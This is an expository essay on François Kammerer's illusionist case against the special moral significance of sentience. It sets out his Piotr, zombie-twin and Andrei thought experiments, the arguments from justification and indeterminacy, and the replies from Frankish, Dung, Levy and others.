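# Criticisms of François Kammerer's ethics without sentience, and his replies

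## What does Kammerer claim about consciousness and moral status?

François Kammerer is a French philosopher of mind at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Much of his work is about consciousness and introspection. He believes that conscious experience, in the sense philosophers find most puzzling, is an illusion, and since 2019 he has published on what that would mean for ethics.

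Kammerer thinks the difference between creatures that can feel and those that can't probably doesn't have the moral importance we give it, and he suggests that we look instead at what creatures want. Much of animal ethics assumes that whether it is wrong to boil a lobster depends on whether the lobster can feel it. The same idea underlies the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, as he notes in *Ethics without sentience* (2022).

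### The terms, and a jammed finger

When you jam a finger in a door, nerves fire, you snatch your hand back, and for a minute you can think of little else. The pain also feels a certain way. Philosophers use *phenomenal consciousness* for mental states that there is "something it is like" to be in, such as feeling pain, seeing a green patch or smelling coffee. Kammerer uses *sentience* for the capacity to have any such state. Some writers reserve the word for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, but he intends his argument to cover every kind of experience, including those that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

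A pain in your finger seems bad partly because of its effects, such as making you drop the shopping or snap at your children. But it also seems bad in itself. Something that is good or bad in itself, apart from its effects, has *intrinsic value*, positive or negative. A creature has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. The usual explanation for why you have moral status and a door does not is that you can feel things.

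*Materialism*, also called physicalism, is the view that minds are nothing more than ordinary material processes. If it is true, the whole episode at the door consists of events in nerves, brain and muscle. Many people find it very hard to see how the throb itself could be only that, and David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, among others, have built well-known arguments against materialism on this difficulty. Illusionists accept materialism and deny that the felt throb exists. According to *strong illusionism*, phenomenal consciousness does not exist but merely seems to. When you attend to your finger, introspection (the mind's access to its own states) represents you as having a state with a special felt quality, but nothing in you has that quality. Some critics argue that this view refutes itself, since seeming to feel something looks like an experience too.

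You are still in a real state that makes you swear and pull the hand away, but introspection misrepresents it as phenomenal. Illusionists call this a *quasi-phenomenal state*, a term from the philosopher Keith Frankish, and in this case the state is quasi-phenomenal pain. *Weak illusionism* is the view that the felt pain does exist but lacks important features that introspection attributes to it, such as being non-physical or immediately known. Kammerer prefers the strong version, but he regards the difference as mainly verbal because the two sides use different names, "quasi-phenomenal pain" and "phenomenal pain", for the same state.

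### Three options for an illusionist

In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019), Kammerer considers whether anything is wrong with torture if nobody has ever felt pain in the phenomenal sense. He surveys the possible answers more than he defends one, and he starts from two theses. The first, Phenomenal Value, is that some ordinary phenomenal properties are enough, or would be enough, to give a situation intrinsic value. Illusionists can accept this thesis while denying that phenomenal properties exist, because it also covers what would have value if they did. The second, Exclusive Phenomenal Value, adds that nothing else in the world can give a situation intrinsic value.

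Kammerer supports the first thesis with the case of Piotr, a man who wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain imaginable. The pain leaves him unable to move or speak, and by morning no trace of it remains in his memory or dispositions. Almost everyone will judge that the hour is bad because of how it feels. The second thesis rests on a shakier intuition, that a world physically identical to ours in which nobody experiences anything would be worthless. Some people share this intuition and others do not. Kammerer points out that the inhabitants of such a world would still have states that play the roles of desire, belief and hope.

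An illusionist who accepts both theses takes the *nihilist* option. On this view, only phenomenal states could make anything good or bad, and there are none, so nothing is good or bad. Kammerer sets this option aside without trying to refute it, as part of the general problem of nihilism, which philosophers have discussed at length on other grounds.

The *moderate* option accepts Phenomenal Value and rejects the exclusive thesis. Felt pain would be bad if it existed, but other things can be bad too, and the pain we really have may be among them. Kammerer argues that, on this option, our pain is probably less bad than we thought. Suppose that the felt quality of a jammed finger would make the situation bad to a certain degree, and that there is no such quality. The pain could then be exactly as bad as we believed only if some non-phenomenal property made it equally bad, and the same would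 have to hold in every other case. Kammerer thinks that would be an amazing coincidence and sees no reason to assume it.

This could mean, as Kammerer acknowledges, that torture and factory farming are less bad than we judge them to be. Someone who thinks that pains, pleasures and other supposedly phenomenal states are the only things with value can partly avoid this consequence by scaling down the value of all of them together, which leaves every comparison between better and worse unchanged. This doesn't work if anything else, such as natural beauty, has value in its own right, because pain then becomes less important relative to that other thing.

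The *conservative* option rejects both theses. It holds that the felt quality of pain never made pain bad, so losing it changes nothing. But a conservative has to explain away the judgment about Piotr, which nearly everyone shares, and still find what does make pain bad, with no guarantee that the answer will match our ordinary judgments.

Kammerer leaned towards the moderate option, mainly because he could find no satisfying way to reject Phenomenal Value. He accepted that pain and pleasure matter somewhat less than we suppose, and that the moral contrast between sentient and non-sentient creatures has to weaken. He was also a little suspicious of any illusionism that left ethics unchanged, because he thought it would be strange if such a drastic change in how we understand the mind made no difference to how we understand value.

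### From illusionists to all materialists

The problem Kammerer raised in 2019 applied only to strong illusionists, who are a small minority. In *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), he extended it to every materialist.

Kammerer begins with the role of sentience in current debates, which he describes as that of a normative "magic bullet", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. It is a single property that separates creatures with a special, higher moral status from those without. We expect that once we know whether fish, bees or machines are sentient, we will know how to treat them. Yet researchers disagree about what sentience is, what produces it and which creatures have it, and they seldom ask why it should confer moral status. Sentience is therefore also a normative "black box", something we trust to settle moral questions without knowing what it is or how it could settle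 them. The will of God once played this role for many people, and Kammerer suggests that the will of the people may play it in politics. A black box is attractive because it replaces a moral question (who has rights?) with an apparently factual one (who is sentient?), though people then argue just as fiercely about the facts.

Kammerer's argument against the magic bullet assumes materialism, because of its success in explaining the mind. He invites readers who reject materialism to treat the argument as conditional on it. If materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness either does not exist or is some set of material processes. If it does not exist, it cannot give anyone moral status. If it is a set of material processes, it must be quite unlike what it seems to be, since it certainly does not seem to be that. Kammerer makes two arguments about this second case. The argument from justification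 is that if introspection misdescribes experience, it cannot give us special certainty about the value of experience. The argument from indeterminacy is that for many creatures there is no fact of the matter about whether they are sentient, while moral status requires one.

The first branch settles little by itself. A strong illusionist could give quasi-phenomenal pain, which does exist, the moral role that phenomenal pain used to have, and go on deciding which creatures have moral status as before. Kammerer sees this and answers that both arguments apply to quasi-phenomenal states as well. His case therefore depends on those two arguments, whichever branch a materialist takes.

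Kammerer draws an analogy with an argument about God. Suppose someone holds that God's will settles what we ought to do. A philosopher who believes only in the natural world will object that either there is no God, or "God" is a name for something natural, such as the whole of nature or aliens running our world as a simulation. If there is no God, there is no divine will to obey. If God is nature or an alien, the original reason for obedience, God's perfect goodness, no longer applies, and neither candidate seems able to make an action right. Kammerer thinks that materialists are in a comparable position with consciousness. The comparison makes his reasoning easy to follow, but it will not persuade someone who is surer that pain is bad than of any theory of the mind. Such a person may instead treat the argument as a reason to reject materialism. Kammerer notes that Brian Cutter does something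 similar, using the threat of indeterminacy as a reason to reject reductive materialism.

Kammerer concludes that phenomenal consciousness is *probably* normatively *insignificant*. "Probably" reflects the limits of his two arguments, one of which removes reasons for believing in the special value of consciousness without showing that the belief is false. "Insignificant" has a narrow sense here, since Kammerer rejects only the view that phenomenal states and sentience matter much more than their closest non-phenomenal counterparts. If a surgeon reset your finger under anaesthetic, for example, your brain might still enter some state close to pain, with nothing felt. Most of us would hardly care about that state, and Kammerer disputes that felt pain matters so much more. In *Sentientism still under threat*, a reply to the philosopher Leonard Dung, Kammerer (2024) calls the view he rejects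 *distinctive sentientism*. Dung defends a weaker view, *weak sentientism*, on which consciousness in some cases contributes in itself to value or moral status. One can accept this and still reject distinctive sentientism, just as, in Kammerer's analogy with sexism, one can deny that men have special rights compared with women without denying that men have rights.

He also had not adopted the conservative option from 2019. In a footnote to the later paper, Kammerer still allows that we can know the value of phenomenal states by reflecting on our concepts of them. As a strong illusionist, he takes this to be knowledge about properties that nothing has.

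### Wanting it to stop

Kammerer suggests that the pain of a jammed finger is bad because you want it to stop and it does not. The same goes for a dog with its paw caught in a door, which wants its pain to end, often intensely. Desire here means a state defined by its role in guiding a creature towards or away from something, whether or not the creature feels anything. We can study such states from the outside. Kammerer argues that because the concept of desire does not depend on introspection, the discovery that introspection misleads us does not damage it in the same way.

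The idea is not new. Carruthers holds a version of it, and Marian Stamp Dawkins, who studies animal welfare, recommends focusing on what animals want while the science of consciousness remains unsettled. Kammerer wants the change to be permanent. He presents desire as one of several attractive replacements, along with a Kantian ethics built on reason. He has since turned against part of the idea, arguing in the abstract of a newer paper on his PhilPeople page that we should probably rule out views on which desires or agency are enough to make AI systems morally significant.

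The 2022 paper closes with three lessons for building an ethics without sentience. The reassuring one is that things can still matter even if consciousness has no special significance. Most of the situations and creatures we cared about may still deserve our care, for reasons unrelated to how anything feels.

Kammerer also warns against replacing sentience with desire as a simple test for moral status. Our everyday concept of desire crudely divides states that he expects to vary greatly, from the simplest attraction or aversion to the way a person cares about a friend. He prefers ethical concepts that come in degrees and that we can refine as we learn more about minds.

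The remaining lesson is that giving up consciousness as the test of moral status weakens one argument for protecting animals. Carruthers also gave up that test, but concluded that people who want to protect animals can carry on much as before. Kammerer disagrees, arguing that we thought the dog's pain was bad partly because we seemed to know from our own case, with great certainty, that pain is bad. Without that certainty, the inference to the dog is weaker, and we cannot keep tacitly relying on it.

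Kammerer offers a speculative history of how we became so sure that pleasure and pain have value. People first saw value in things themselves, such as goodness in a cool drink or badness in a predator. By the time of Protagoras, Democritus and Epicurus, some had come to doubt that objects could have such properties. They located value in pleasure and pain instead, where it could be exactly as it appeared. Kammerer thinks materialism also makes it doubtful that pleasure and pain have such value. He leaves open how we could then justify our beliefs about value, and how much the concept of value itself would have to change.

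## Does illusionism refute itself, and would the ethics fall with it?

Many people who meet strong illusionism for the first time conclude that it could not possibly be true. If your jammed finger only seems to hurt, surely the seeming already hurts. Written out, the argument has two premises:

1. To be under an illusion is to have an experience, since something has to appear to you in some way.
2. With experiences, seeming and being coincide. If you seem to be in pain, you are in pain.
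3. So anyone under the illusion of being conscious is conscious, and the illusion is no illusion.

Arianna Beghetto, in *The Realist Dilemma*, calls the second premise "No-Gap". She reports that many realists (philosophers who believe that phenomenal consciousness exists) consider it irrefutable. John Searle made this point in the 1990s against Daniel Dennett, the most important forerunner of today's illusionists. Unlike Searle, David Chalmers thinks illusionism is implausible and false but not incoherent. *Establishing illusionism* (2019) reports and disputes his verdict.

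Illusionists reply that an illusion doesn't have to be an experience. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, defines being under an illusion as reacting as you would if the thing were really there and being disposed to believe that it is. Leonard Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, does not defend illusionism but thinks this objection fails because it confuses two senses of "seem". The word can mean that you have an experience of something, or that you believe it, as when it seems to you that you left the oven on. Illusionists claim only that we seem to have phenomenal experiences in the sense that we believe we have them, which is not a contradiction.

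This illusion persists after you check, unlike the worry about the oven. Kammerer compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them.

This reply answers the charge that illusionism contradicts itself, since that takes only a consistent reading of the word "seem", though illusionism may still be false. A critic may complain that the reply begs the question by assuming that there can be seeming without experience in the very case where that is hardest to believe. But the critic's own argument begs the question more seriously, because it assumes that every illusion is a phenomenal experience, and nobody who doubts that such experiences exist will grant that. Beghetto also concludes that illusionists can oppose No-Gap and that refuting them is harder than most realists suppose.

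### Why it sounds absurd

In *La conception illusionniste de la conscience phénoménale*, a survey in French, Kammerer grants that No-Gap is extremely intuitive and says that illusionists must also explain why. He calls this the illusion meta-problem. In *Can you believe it?* (2018), he argues that the leading illusionist theories don't solve it.

One of these theories comes from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who compares our resistance to illusionism with the resistance Newton met when he claimed that white light is a mixture of colours. People found Newton's claim hard to believe because our visual system represents white as simple. Kammerer thinks the comparison misses how strange illusionism is. He is very confident that he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine being wrong, because he might be dreaming or hallucinating. But when he tries to imagine that he only seems to be having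 an experience of a friend's red dress, he is not sure what to imagine, because seeming to have the experience seems to be enough for having it.

Kammerer's own hypothesis is that humans share an innate, implicit theory of mind and knowledge, which shapes how we think of our experiences when we introspect. It represents them as things we could not be wrong about in this way, so the idea of an illusory experience seems like nonsense to us. If Kammerer is right, No-Gap would feel obvious even if it were false, so the feeling would be poor evidence for it. But he admits that illusionists have a lot of work to do before they can establish such an explanation.

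Realists can also give up the charge of incoherence and say that the existence of pain is more obvious than any premise an illusionist could use against it. Chalmers calls this the Moorean argument, after G. E. Moore, who offered his two hands as proof of an external world. Kammerer's main reply is in *How can you be so sure?* (2022), where he argues that realists cannot adequately support the argument's crucial premise "without begging the question against illusionism".

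In the survey, he adds that common sense may defeat purely philosophical arguments but often loses to science. Physics has taught us, contrary to what seems obvious, that a table's surface is no longer coloured if you divide it finely enough, and that two events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another. The case for illusionism also relies on science, because it depends on the prospect of explaining all our beliefs about consciousness without mentioning phenomenal states.

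A realist can reply that pain is more certain than anything about tables. Kammerer asks whether we could also explain that extra certainty without assuming that it is correct. If we could, it would be correct only by coincidence. Each side can repeat its argument at a higher level, but Kammerer expects the realist to lose eventually because the claims soon become too complicated for anyone to call obvious. He also points out that being unable to give up a belief is different from being justified in holding it. That seems right, but his reply still depends partly on the assumption that cognitive science will succeed in explaining our certainty this way, and someone in pain might reasonably reject that assumption.

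### Has anyone ever suffered?

Galen Strawson objects to illusionism on moral grounds. If illusionists are right, he writes, then despite all the disease, torture and genocide in history, "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain". He hopes the idea will not spread beyond universities and convince some specialist in computing or robotics who has great power over our lives. Kammerer notes that this is difficult to turn into an argument, because a view can have unbearable consequences and still be true.

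Frankish replies that Strawson has misread the view. He compares it to Hippocrates' denial that epilepsy was a divine affliction, which was not a denial that people had seizures. Frankish imagines someone punching him on the nose to convert him to realism. He would strongly dislike the resulting state, and both sides could point to it and call it pain. They disagree about whether the state has an irreducibly subjective quality that only the person in it could know. Frankish thinks it consists of the punch's effects on him, which are to seize his attention, disrupt his thinking and produce an overwhelming desire for relief. In his view pain is bad because of these reactions, so consciousness, understood by what it does, is still a source of value.

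Frankish applies this to Piotr, the man with the nightly hour of agony. Kammerer had also described Zombie Piotr, a physically identical twin who feels nothing in the phenomenal sense, and thought it unlikely that the twin's nights were exactly as bad. Frankish observes that he has to recall his own worst pain to imagine Piotr's. If illusionism is true, he is recalling a functional state (one defined by its role in the mind), and Zombie Piotr is in the same kind of state. The two cases then differ only in the theory Frankish attaches to them, so it is no coincidence that they are equally bad.

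Frankish also asks what would be left of Piotr's pain without its functional side, which includes the racing heart, the fear, the wish for relief and even the belief that he is in pain. Frankish cannot imagine what remains, and he suspects that having all the reactions without the phenomenal quality would be worse than having the quality without the reactions. A realist could reply that fear and discomfort are themselves felt, and that our failure to imagine the feeling apart from the reactions is little evidence about which of them is bad.

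Dung reaches a similar position in his 2022 paper, though only on the condition that illusionism is true. He gives three arguments that quasi-phenomenal states would then have all the value we had credited to phenomenal ones. The first, which he takes from Luke Muehlhauser, is that when your finger hurts and you judge something like "whatever this is, it's really bad", your judgement is about the state you are actually in, whatever its nature. Second, Dung argues that any example philosophers use to show the value of phenomenal states, such as a person in recurring agony, supports the value of quasi-phenomenal states equally well, since those would be the only states the person was ever in. Third, he argues that the alternatives are worse, because nihilism is hard to accept and moderates struggle to explain why torture is extremely bad.

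In *Defending Sentientism*, Walter Veit and Heather Browning take the same side, though they are replying to the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, another critic of consciousness-based ethics, and not to Kammerer. They hold views close to illusionism and still believe that only creatures with feelings have moral status. They write that whether feelings are "illusions" makes no difference to their moral relevance. They cite Dung for the detailed case and add little to it.

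Kammerer had already rejected this route in *Ethics without sentience* because he thinks his two arguments also apply to quasi-phenomenal states. In particular, he thinks we cannot establish their value by introspection either.

This is a good answer to Dung's first argument. If you see a coiled garden hose at dusk and think "whatever that is, it's dangerous", your thought is about the hose, but it is false. Similarly, "whatever this is, it's really bad" can pick out the right state without giving us any reason to believe that the state is bad. Dung's other arguments mostly show how much we would have to revise our moral judgements if quasi-phenomenal states lacked this value. That will trouble anyone who wants to keep those judgements as they are, but Kammerer expected some of them to change.

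Frankish is harder to answer in this way, because he does not rely on introspection to explain why pain is bad. He appeals to pain's effects on us, and argues that our belief that we are in a bad state is justified because such effects reliably produce it. This assumes that the effects make the state bad, which is what he needs to show. Still, a prominent effect is the overwhelming desire for relief, which puts Frankish close to Kammerer's own suggestion about desire. Frankish also expects consciousness to come in many kinds and degrees, and he wants us to ask how we should care about a creature instead of whether we should. He and Kammerer seem to disagree less about which things matter than about whether "consciousness" is still a useful name for them. Kammerer's 2022 paper predates Frankish's article, so it does not address what Frankish says about Piotr.

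### If strong illusionism is false

Even if the self-refutation argument works, few philosophers would have to change their minds. In a 2020 survey that Kammerer cites, about 4.5 per cent chose eliminativism about consciousness, roughly the claim that it does not exist. His 2022 argument is also aimed at materialists who are not eliminativists, and it requires only weak illusionism.

Whether weak illusionism survives depends on how we read No-Gap. The premise might mean only that if you seem to have an experience, you do have one. This would refute strong illusionism but not weak illusionism or Kammerer's ethics. Or it might mean that an experience is exactly as it seems in every respect. That would also refute weak illusionism and any materialism Kammerer thinks plausible, since experience does not seem to be a material process. But the premise is much less obviously true on the second reading.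 A nervous patient might briefly take the cold of a dentist's probe for pain, and it is at least not absurd to say he was wrong about what he felt.

The fallback is open to an objection from Kammerer himself, who called weak illusionism unstable in 2019. His French survey suggests why. Weak illusionists accept that phenomenal consciousness exists, so they still have to explain how matter could produce it. They may be able to avoid this problem only by turning their view into strong illusionism in different words.

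A materialist who moves from strong to weak illusionism may therefore still face the problem that strong illusionists hoped to escape, and Kammerer's ethical argument will then rest on a less attractive form of materialism. If the two views differ only in wording, the move makes no substantive difference, but the self-refutation argument is then only an objection to the strong illusionist's choice of words and does little to threaten the ethics.

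Opponents can also accept Kammerer's reasoning but use it to argue against materialism. They can say that pain plainly has a special moral significance, that it would not have this significance if materialism were true, and that materialism is therefore false. Brian Cutter (2017) makes an argument of this kind about indeterminacy in *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness*. According to Kammerer, Cutter uses series of cases that shade into one another to argue that reductive materialists must accept that consciousness is sometimes indeterminate. Kammerer concludes that consciousness cannot settle who has moral status, whereas Cutter concludes that reductive materialism is false.

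Kammerer answers that this requires moral judgements we can justify independently of introspection, and that the argument would count against materialism in general, not just against his ethics. The second point will not worry Cutter, who is happy to give up reductive materialism.

The first point is more serious. We may well know without introspection that torture is wrong, but someone who thinks pain is bad because we want it to stop can agree. The reversed argument needs the narrower judgement that pain, because of how it feels, matters far more than any similar state without the feeling would. Kammerer thinks we arrive at this judgement by reflecting on our concept of pain, but we usually form that concept by introspecting our own pains. An opponent who wants to use the judgement against materialism therefore needs to support it some other way.

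## Is suffering bad if no badness is felt?

Kammerer himself has provided some of the best support for the judgement that pain matters because of how it feels. In 2019 he described three imaginary cases to test what illusionists can say about value. The cases also raise a problem for the account of pain he suggested three years later, on which a jammed finger is bad because you want the pain to stop and it doesn't.

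### Piotr, his twin and Andrei

In Kammerer's Pure Suffering case, Piotr spends an hour in agony every night and forgets it by morning. The details rule out some explanations of why the hour is bad. Piotr can't move or cry out, so the badness doesn't lie in his behaviour, and the hour leaves no memory or trauma, so it doesn't lie in the after-effects either. The badness could still lie in the feeling or in Piotr's desperate wish for it to end.

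On one view, pain is bad because it frustrates a desire. This would explain why a masochist who enjoys her pain and wants it to continue doesn't seem to be in a bad state, even if she has much the same sensation as anyone else. To test the view, we need a case where the desire is present without the feeling. In the case called Pure Zombie Suffering, Piotr's zombie twin goes through the same hour and feels nothing. He still judges that everything is awful and ardently wants it to stop, in the sense that he has states that play those roles. If frustrated desire is all that makes pain bad, his nights are exactly as bad as Piotr's.

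Kammerer finds it very hard to see them that way. He thinks the twin's situation is bad in some way, and that some of us would feel empathy for the twin, but it seems to him less bad than Piotr's.

In the third case, Inverted Bliss-Suffering, Piotr's friend Natasha has a related condition that gives her an hour of bliss every night. Another man, Andrei, feels exactly what Natasha feels, but his brain and functional states are exactly like Piotr's. He feels nothing but bliss, yet he judges that everything is awful and wants it to stop. The desire account again implies that his nights are as bad as Piotr's. Kammerer calls this implication "intuitively unacceptable", though he doesn't claim that the two situations really differ in value.

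He suspects that we find the desire account plausible partly because we tacitly imagine the desire as felt. The account says that pain is bad because the sufferer wants it to stop, and it loses much of its appeal once we suppose that this desire isn't felt, as we must with the twin and Andrei.

Andrei's case is weaker evidence than the twin's. It is hard to imagine a man who feels only bliss and wants it to end without slipping into picturing a man who is enjoying himself. Kammerer notes that the case also needs the assumption that the way a state feels doesn't by itself settle any physical facts about it. Frankish probably wouldn't accept this, since he can't imagine what would be left of a pain without its functional side.

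One might try to explain away the intuition about the twin using Peter Carruthers's argument that we can't properly imagine unconscious mental states and so wrongly conclude that they don't matter at all. Kammerer answers that this can't be the whole explanation, because he does see something bad in the twin's state and still sees a large difference between it and Piotr's.

He prefers another explanation. If illusionism is true, we are all in the twin's position, but we may believe so deeply that our own pain is really felt that we can't help seeing the twin as lacking something we have. Frankish defends illusionism in a similar way. But if this explanation is right, the intuition should fade whenever an illusionist is most convinced of illusionism, and Kammerer, himself an illusionist, doesn't find it obvious that it does. An illusionist could reply that nobody ever fully believes the theory,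 but Kammerer worries that this reply would start to look untestable.

These cases count against the claim that a frustrated desire accounts for all the badness we see in agony, but not against the weaker claim that it accounts for some of it. In 2022 Kammerer called for a concept of desire that involves no feeling, but he did not revisit the twin or Andrei to see whether the account could handle them with such a concept.

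### The argument from justification

What he did offer in 2022 was a reason to distrust the impression that feeling makes such a difference. This is the argument from justification, which Kammerer thinks may be more serious than the argument from indeterminacy because it assumes less. It goes roughly as follows:

1. We believe that felt pain and pleasure have a special value, far greater than that of the most similar unfelt states, mainly because this seems obvious when we attend to our own.
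2. If materialism is true, our pains and pleasures are material processes.
3. Introspection presents them as something quite different, for example as simple, non-physical and immediately known.
4. So introspection misdescribes these states, and so do the concepts we form by introspecting.
5. If a source misdescribes a thing this badly, we can't rely on it for near-certain knowledge of that thing's value.
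6. So our belief in the special value of felt pain and pleasure loses its main support.

Kammerer leaves open whether the belief loses all its justification or only a good part of it. Even if it loses only part, he thinks it is no better justified than our other moral impressions, which have often been wrong. For example, most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery, and Kant thought masturbation was very bad.

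Suppose neuroscientists found a single brain process that is present whenever we report an experience and that every animal clearly has or clearly lacks. We would then know which animals are conscious, but we would still have to ask why this process should matter so much, since it is nothing like what we thought we were introspecting.

This may seem to conflict with Kammerer's 2019 argument that doubts about introspection are not enough to overturn our verdict on Piotr. We judge that Piotr's night is bad from our concept of pain, not by introspection, since none of us has lived through it. That concept seems to include badness, which is why an intrinsically good pain is so hard to conceive. Kammerer compared this to hallucinating a dragon. When you find out that the dragon isn't there, you can still say that it would be big, scaly and frightful if it were.

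The two papers are consistent if we distinguish pain as we conceive of it from the state we are actually in. If someone mistakes a coat on a hook for a dragon, the fact that a dragon would be frightful gives them no reason to fear the coat. Similarly, felt pain would be terrible if it existed as we conceive of it, but this tells us nothing secure about our actual state when we jam a finger. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Kammerer adds that the problem is harder to escape if we know pain's badness through a concept. Someone who thinks we perceive the badness directly can hope that introspection is right about the badness, even if it is wrong about other features of pain. Someone who infers the badness from the concept has to find a part of the concept that is true of our real states and is also enough to support the inference, and Kammerer doubts that anyone can.

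This gives Kammerer an answer to his own three cases, since our verdicts on Piotr, the twin and Andrei are all about pain as we conceive it. They may show how much worse things would be if pain were really like that, but they can't show that the pain we actually have is bad because of how it feels. This is a good answer if materialism is true, but it leaves him without an explanation of how we know that real pain is bad at all. In 2019 he expected this to be the hardest part of the problem. He was drawn to the idea that we learn it through empathy with other people's pain, but he wasn't sure this would work, partly because people can also empathize with inanimate objects.

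### Dung's defence of sentience

Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, supports the ordinary view in three ways. The first is introspection, since pain strikes us as bad when we have it. The second is a theoretical argument that some experiences are enough to give a creature moral status, because it is wrong to frustrate a creature's interests without good reason, and a creature that consciously feels pain has an interest in the pain's going away. The third is that this would explain familiar duties, such as the duty to anaesthetise a patient before surgery.

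For his third kind of support, he compares nearly identical cases, only one of which involves consciousness. An operation is less bad if an anaesthetic keeps the patient from feeling it, even apart from any lasting harm. The unhappiness of a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, is bad in itself, but we have no such worry about a patient in a coma.

Almost everyone will agree with these verdicts, but the cases differ in more than whether pain is felt. An anaesthetised patient doesn't want the surgeon to stop, and a comatose patient presumably doesn't want anything. Someone who thinks pain is bad because it involves a frustrated desire would therefore expect the same verdicts. Kammerer noted in 2019 that unconscious pain of this sort probably also works differently from conscious pain.

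The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, finds a similar mix-up in an example of Gwen Bradford's. A prisoner wants his children to flourish, and they do, but he can't find out. Bradford thinks he would be much better off if he were aware of it in experience. Levy replies that the prisoner lacks information, which he could have whether or not having it felt like anything. To isolate the feeling, we need a case like Piotr's twin, where everything else stays the same. The intuition about that case does favour Dung, but the case is much stranger than surgery.

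Dung's main objection is to the argument from justification. He accepts that introspection gets the nature of experience wrong, but points out that it gets other things right. Materialists don't deny, for example, that you can tell that you are in pain or that you are seeing a red tomato. Dung argues that the judgement "this is bad" is also reliable. In his view, the errors of introspection all make experience look like something other than an ordinary physical or functional process. "I am in pain" is neutral about whether experience is such a process, and so is "this is bad", because a state can be both purely physical and bad without contradiction.

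Dung anticipates the reply that pain seems bad only because it doesn't seem like a mere process, and that we would have no reason to mind it if we thought of it as the brain making information widely available. He answers, as he did in 2022, that our judgement that pain is bad is about the state itself, whatever its nature.

The objection shows that we could be wrong about what pain is without being wrong about whether it is bad, but it doesn't show that introspection is reliable about value. We trust people to tell pain from the sight of a tomato partly because we can check what they say against the injury or the tomato. We have no such way to check whether a state is as bad as it seems, so the judgement "this is bad" may be as mistaken as the one about the garden hose.

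Dung mentions another possible response in a footnote. If our sense that consciousness is non-physical comes mostly from culture and history, then whatever distorted that belief may not have distorted our belief about the value of consciousness. Dung doesn't rely on this response, which would need evidence about where both beliefs come from.

### Kammerer's reply

Kammerer replied in 2024, first objecting that Dung had defended only weak sentientism, whereas his target was the stronger, distinctive kind. If mental states had value because they were complex enough, and all conscious states and some unconscious ones were complex enough, weak sentientism would be true, but consciousness would make no special difference. Similarly, he grants in his comparison with sexism that being a man brings rights, but only because a man is a human being.

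Kammerer adds that weak sentientism is too weak to guide us in practice, because it leaves open whether a felt pain is worse than a very similar unfelt one. That is a fair criticism of the view as Dung defines it. But Dung also says that consciousness should have "an indispensable and central role in our ethical deliberation", and he intends his surgical example to show a sharp contrast in value. If Dung's evidence were good, it would also support the stronger view, so Kammerer still has to answer it. He gives three reasons why the judgement about value doesn't escape.

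One argument is that near-certainty is easy to lose. Someone who thinks the Bible contains some historical truth among many errors won't change their mind much on finding another mistake, but someone who thinks it is the infallible word of God should be badly shaken. Many people have treated the badness of felt pain as beyond doubt, so learning that introspection makes systematic mistakes should shake them too. This argument works against anyone who claims certainty, but a more modest sentientist can say that introspection is fallible and still gives some support to the belief that pain is bad.

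Kammerer also gives another reason for doubt, which he had not given in 2022. In introspection, our experiences seem to be immediately known, but if materialism is true, they aren't. This apparent immediacy is plausibly why their value seemed beyond doubt. He compares this to trusting a message that a certain person is uniquely reliable. If the message turns out to be mistaken, you should trust that person less, even if you have no direct evidence against them.

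This is his best point, because it works even if Dung is right that "this is bad" is neutral about the nature of pain. The judgement may have nothing in common with the errors and still get its authority from one of them. But the comparison also shows the point's limits, since a person who loses a false reputation for perfect reliability may still be a fairly good witness.

Kammerer's remaining reason uses Dung's method of sorting judgements against him. Distinctive sentientism needs not just the judgement "this is bad" but one like "this is bad in a way that similar unfelt states are not". That judgement sets experience apart from everything else, as does the mistaken judgement that experience is non-physical, whereas telling pain from the smell of hot chocolate does not. Kammerer therefore argues that the judgement belongs with the mistaken ones. He admits that this won't settle the matter,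 since an opponent can propose yet another way of grouping the judgements.

A simpler problem for the sentientist is that introspection alone can't show that felt pain is much worse than unfelt pain, because nobody has ever introspected an unfelt pain. We have to imagine the unfelt state and compare the two, as we did with Piotr and his twin. That comparison relies on intuitions that come from our concepts, and in his 2024 reply Kammerer expressly sets these aside, saying only that his argument challenges them too. He therefore doesn't answer in detail the kind of evidence that most directly supports distinctive sentientism. He does answer it in the footnote in the 2022 paper, but that answer is only as strong as the case for thinking that our concept of pain badly misdescribes our pains.

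In his reply, Kammerer concludes that our introspective justification is undercut "to some substantive degree", but says the exact degree is hard to assess. This is enough to remove the special certainty that pain's badness seemed to have. Whether we should still think felt pain is much worse than unfelt pain depends on how much justification is left, and neither Kammerer nor Dung has a way to measure that.

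### Value without consciousness

Other philosophers are divided about whether anything could matter morally without being conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, call the debates about consciousness and moral status "far from settled". They cite Kammerer's 2022 paper in connection with a short argument that if nothing is conscious and some things have moral status, then consciousness can't be necessary for moral status. The argument is correct, but it doesn't show what makes suffering bad.

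Levy agrees with Kammerer on most points. He thinks that much of what makes us matter could be present in a being that feels nothing. In one of his examples, a man named Donald is conscious only on and off but otherwise thinks and behaves normally. Donald makes a series of racist remarks, all of them in character, and we would hold him responsible for all of them, not only the ones he made while conscious. But Levy makes an exception for pain, which he thinks is bad in large part because of how it seems. He also doesn't rely on Kammerer's starting point, because even weak illusionism is a minority view.

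Joshua Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, is tempted to go further. A zombie could know that a sunset is beautiful and make plans based on what it knows to be valuable, and he finds it compelling that such a being deserves a chance to carry them out. He notes that the zombie's mental states could still lack intrinsic value. If so, we might wrong Piotr's twin by wrecking his plans even though his nightly hour is not bad in itself. Shepherd's argument therefore supports Kammerer's view of moral status but does little to support his view of suffering.

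Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, is closer to an opponent. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, and he judges fairly strongly that we should save the human. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because even a small chance that zombies matter would justify it. So he allows that zombies may have some moral status, but thinks consciousness matters a great deal.

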